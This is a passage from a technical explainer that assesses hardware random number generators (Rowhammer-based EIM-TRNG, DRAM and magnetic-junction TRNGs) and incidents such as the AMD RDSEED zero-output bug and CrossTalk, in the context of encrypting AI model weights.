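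The real figure could be lower still, because the 256 bits are neighbours in one row, and any that never flip are just part of the stored weights. If ten of these cells were perfectly unpredictable and the rest stable, an attacker who knew the original weights, for instance because they came from a public model, would have 1,024 keys to try. Hashing a longer stretch would solve this, as it does in other generators, but only once someone has measured the min-entropy.

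The same attacker may not have to guess at all. NIST requires developers to shield the noise source from adversaries as far as possible, but here the noise source is memory that the attacker can read. If the key is a copy of 256 consecutive bits in the encryption row, and that row stays in memory, the attacker only needs to find where those bits start, and an 8-kilobyte row has about 65,000 possible starting positions. The paper also describes the key as a record of which bits flipped, which would avoid this problem if the record stayed secret.

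### What the page swaps leave untested

The accuracy results come from swapping pages and not from encrypting anything with the 256-bit key, so they are little evidence of the key's strength. Zhou and colleagues did not test pages chosen by a CSPRNG, but the results would have been the same, because a classifier's accuracy depends on which weights are out of place and not on how they were picked.

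They also did not test a thief who knows the method and tries to reverse it. Such a thief could swap two pages, check the model on a few hundred pictures, and keep the change if the errors fell. Goldstein and colleagues' filter-swapping scheme withstood a similar search, so the page swaps might too. The thief was also assumed to have only 1 per cent of the data, whereas *DeepSteal*, which shares an author with *EIM-TRNG*, gave its attacker up to 10 per cent.

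Bit flips alone would disguise the weights poorly. If 30 of the 32,768 bits in a 4-kilobyte page flipped, the thief would still have more than 99.9 per cent of the bits right. The most damaging flips make a weight enormous, and the thief could find those by looking for values outside the layer's normal range, as some defences against bit-flip attacks do.

The paper's comparison with other generators lists "No buffer/key" as a security advantage, yet step 5 puts a key in SRAM. The protection then depends on keeping that SRAM private. A chip that can keep 256 bits private could just as well store a key from a CSPRNG and use it with AES-GCM, which would encrypt every bit of the weights.

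AES-GCM would also detect changes. Zhou and colleagues say that their framework protects against tampering, but it has no tag or checksum, and none of their experiments alters the stored weights. The method also works only on memory that is vulnerable to Rowhammer, so an operator who installed such memory to generate keys would make it easier for a hostile tenant to flip bits in the weights.

### Other generators in memory chips

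Hammering is an unusually slow way to get randomness from memory. Most of the alternatives also rely on the amplifier that reads each cell, but they bring it close to the halfway voltage by quicker means. Zhou and colleagues compare several:

| Generator | Source of randomness | Time for first output | Output per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIM-TRNG | Hammering neighbouring rows | Over 1,500 µs | 0.1–1 megabits |
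| DRNG | Contents of memory at power-on | Over 6,400 µs | 0.1–0.5 megabits |
| FracDRAM | Interrupting the opening of a row | 0.0175 µs | 15–20 megabits |
| QUAC-TRNG | Opening four rows at once | 1.94 µs | 3,440 megabits |
| D-RaNGe | Reading before the amplifier is ready | 1.5 µs | 7,480 megabits |

EIM-TRNG also uses about 80,000 times as much energy per bit as QUAC-TRNG. Zhou and colleagues accept this because a computer can make the key in advance and the faster methods need unusual commands or timings. They also argue that attackers may be able to predict or profile some of the other methods.

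Even the slowest generator in the table can produce a 256-bit key in a few milliseconds, but masking needs far more random bits. The small image model described earlier needed 240 million a second, at least 240 times what EIM-TRNG can produce. A CSPRNG with one good seed could supply them.

QUAC-TRNG follows the standard pattern more closely than EIM-TRNG does. It opens the rows, lets the amplifiers settle at random, and hashes the result with SHA-256 to get 256-bit numbers. A generator like this could be useful for seeding a CSPRNG in a small device with no dedicated noise source.

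### Magnets that flip half the time

*Securing generative artificial intelligence with parallel magnetic tunnel junction true randomness* (Bao, Yang and Yang, 2025) describes a random number generator made of tiny magnetic switches. Each switch has two magnetic layers, one fixed and one that a pulse of current can reverse. The researchers tuned the pulse so that heat determined whether the layer reversed, which happened about half the time. Sixteen switches produced 1.6 million bits a second.

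The raw bits failed 13 of NIST's 15 statistical tests, because the odds of a 0 or a 1 drifted and the readings may have influenced one another. The bits passed all 15 tests after conditioning, either by XORing three bits into one or by hashing. Bao and colleagues then used the conditioned bits as the random inputs of an image generator. For one category of picture, the number of pairs that looked too much alike fell by a factor of 18.6.

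That comparison was with their own raw, biased bits. They also tested a 32-bit shift register, a simple PRNG that fails two of the statistical tests, but no CSPRNG. They accept that CSPRNGs are secure and object mainly to the energy CSPRNGs use, which they put at tens to hundreds of nanojoules per bit. At 100 nanojoules per bit, a 256-bit key would take about 26 millionths of a joule. The saving could matter for a battery-powered device that needs a constant stream of random bits, but not for one that only needs a key. The experiment was about the variety of a model's pictures, not about protecting its weights.

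### When the hardware gets it wrong

Modern processors have built-in TRNGs, which programs use through special instructions. One such instruction, RDSEED, returns a random number and sets a flag to show whether it succeeded. *x86/amd* (Price, 2025), a message sent to Linux developers that October, reported that RDSEED on AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes returned 0 while flagging success. Under heavy memory load, this happened in more than 10 per cent of the calls flagged as successful.

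AMD confirmed the fault in the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the instruction, but not in the 64-bit version. It rated the severity as high, because someone with an account on the machine might be able to influence the numbers. The fixes came out between late October and late December. In the meantime, AMD suggested that programs use the 64-bit version or treat every 0 as a failure.

The harm this could do depends on how a program uses the numbers. Suppose one value in ten is 0, independently of the others. A 256-bit key made of eight 32-bit values would contain at least one 0 more than half the time, but it would still have at least 160 unpredictable bits in more than 99 per cent of cases. A 96-bit nonce made of three values would be all zeros for about one file in 1,000, so a developer who encrypted thousands of files with one key would probably use that nonce more than once. If a mask is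 0, the other share equals the weight and so reveals it.

Linux itself was probably safe. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains its random number generator, calculated in the same discussion that the generator takes 768 bits from RDSEED before its first output. Losing a tenth of them would leave about 690, well above the 256 it needs. Linux also uses other sources. He advised programmers to get random numbers from the operating system and never to call RDSEED directly.

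Donenfeld also pointed out that a related instruction, RDRAND, passes everything through a CSPRNG inside the processor. If zeros were getting into that generator's seed, its output would still look normal. Users therefore can't check the source themselves and have to rely on the manufacturer's health tests.

Flawless random numbers can also leak. In 2020, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam disclosed CrossTalk, an attack on Intel processors. These processors' cores shared a buffer that briefly held the results of RDRAND and RDSEED, and a program on one core could read what another core had just received. The researchers recovered a signing key from an SGX-protected program by reading the random numbers it used for a single signature. Intel released an update that clears the buffer but makes the instructions slower.

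In small devices, a hardware generator may need time to collect enough noise, and a program that requests output too soon gets an error code. Dan Petro and Allan Cecil of the security firm Bishop Fox reported in 2021 that software in connected devices often ignores this code and uses whatever comes back, which may be zeros. SP 800-90C requires programs to check the code and treat any output that comes with a failure as invalid. Together with the COLDCARD wallets, whose software never called the hardware generator, these cases suggest that adding a TRNG to a design is easier than making sure it works and programs use it properly.

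### When a physical source is necessary

A device that makes its own keys needs a source of unpredictable bits. A router or robot starting for the first time may have no source except its hardware. But it doesn't always need its own TRNG. Under NIST's RBG1 design, the factory can load one secret seed over a physically secure connection, and the device can run a CSPRNG from that seed for the rest of its life. A device built this way can't reseed, so if an attacker ever copies the generator's state, all its later keys are exposed.

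Servers need a physical source for the same reason. A server that may have had an intruder, or that started from a copied snapshot, should reseed before it makes new keys or nonces. An ordinary server processor already has a suitable source, which the operating system mixes with others.

Replacing AES with a truly random key as long as the file would require far more hardware randomness. A 140 GB model would need 1.12 trillion random bits, which EIM-TRNG would take about 13 days to generate at its top speed.

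If the CSPRNG already has a secret seed with 256 bits of min-entropy, replacing its output with hardware bits makes the encrypted file no more secure in practice. It also doesn't stop an attacker from reading the decrypted weights from GPU memory, training an imitation on the model's answers or flipping bits in memory, because none of these attacks involves guessing a random number.
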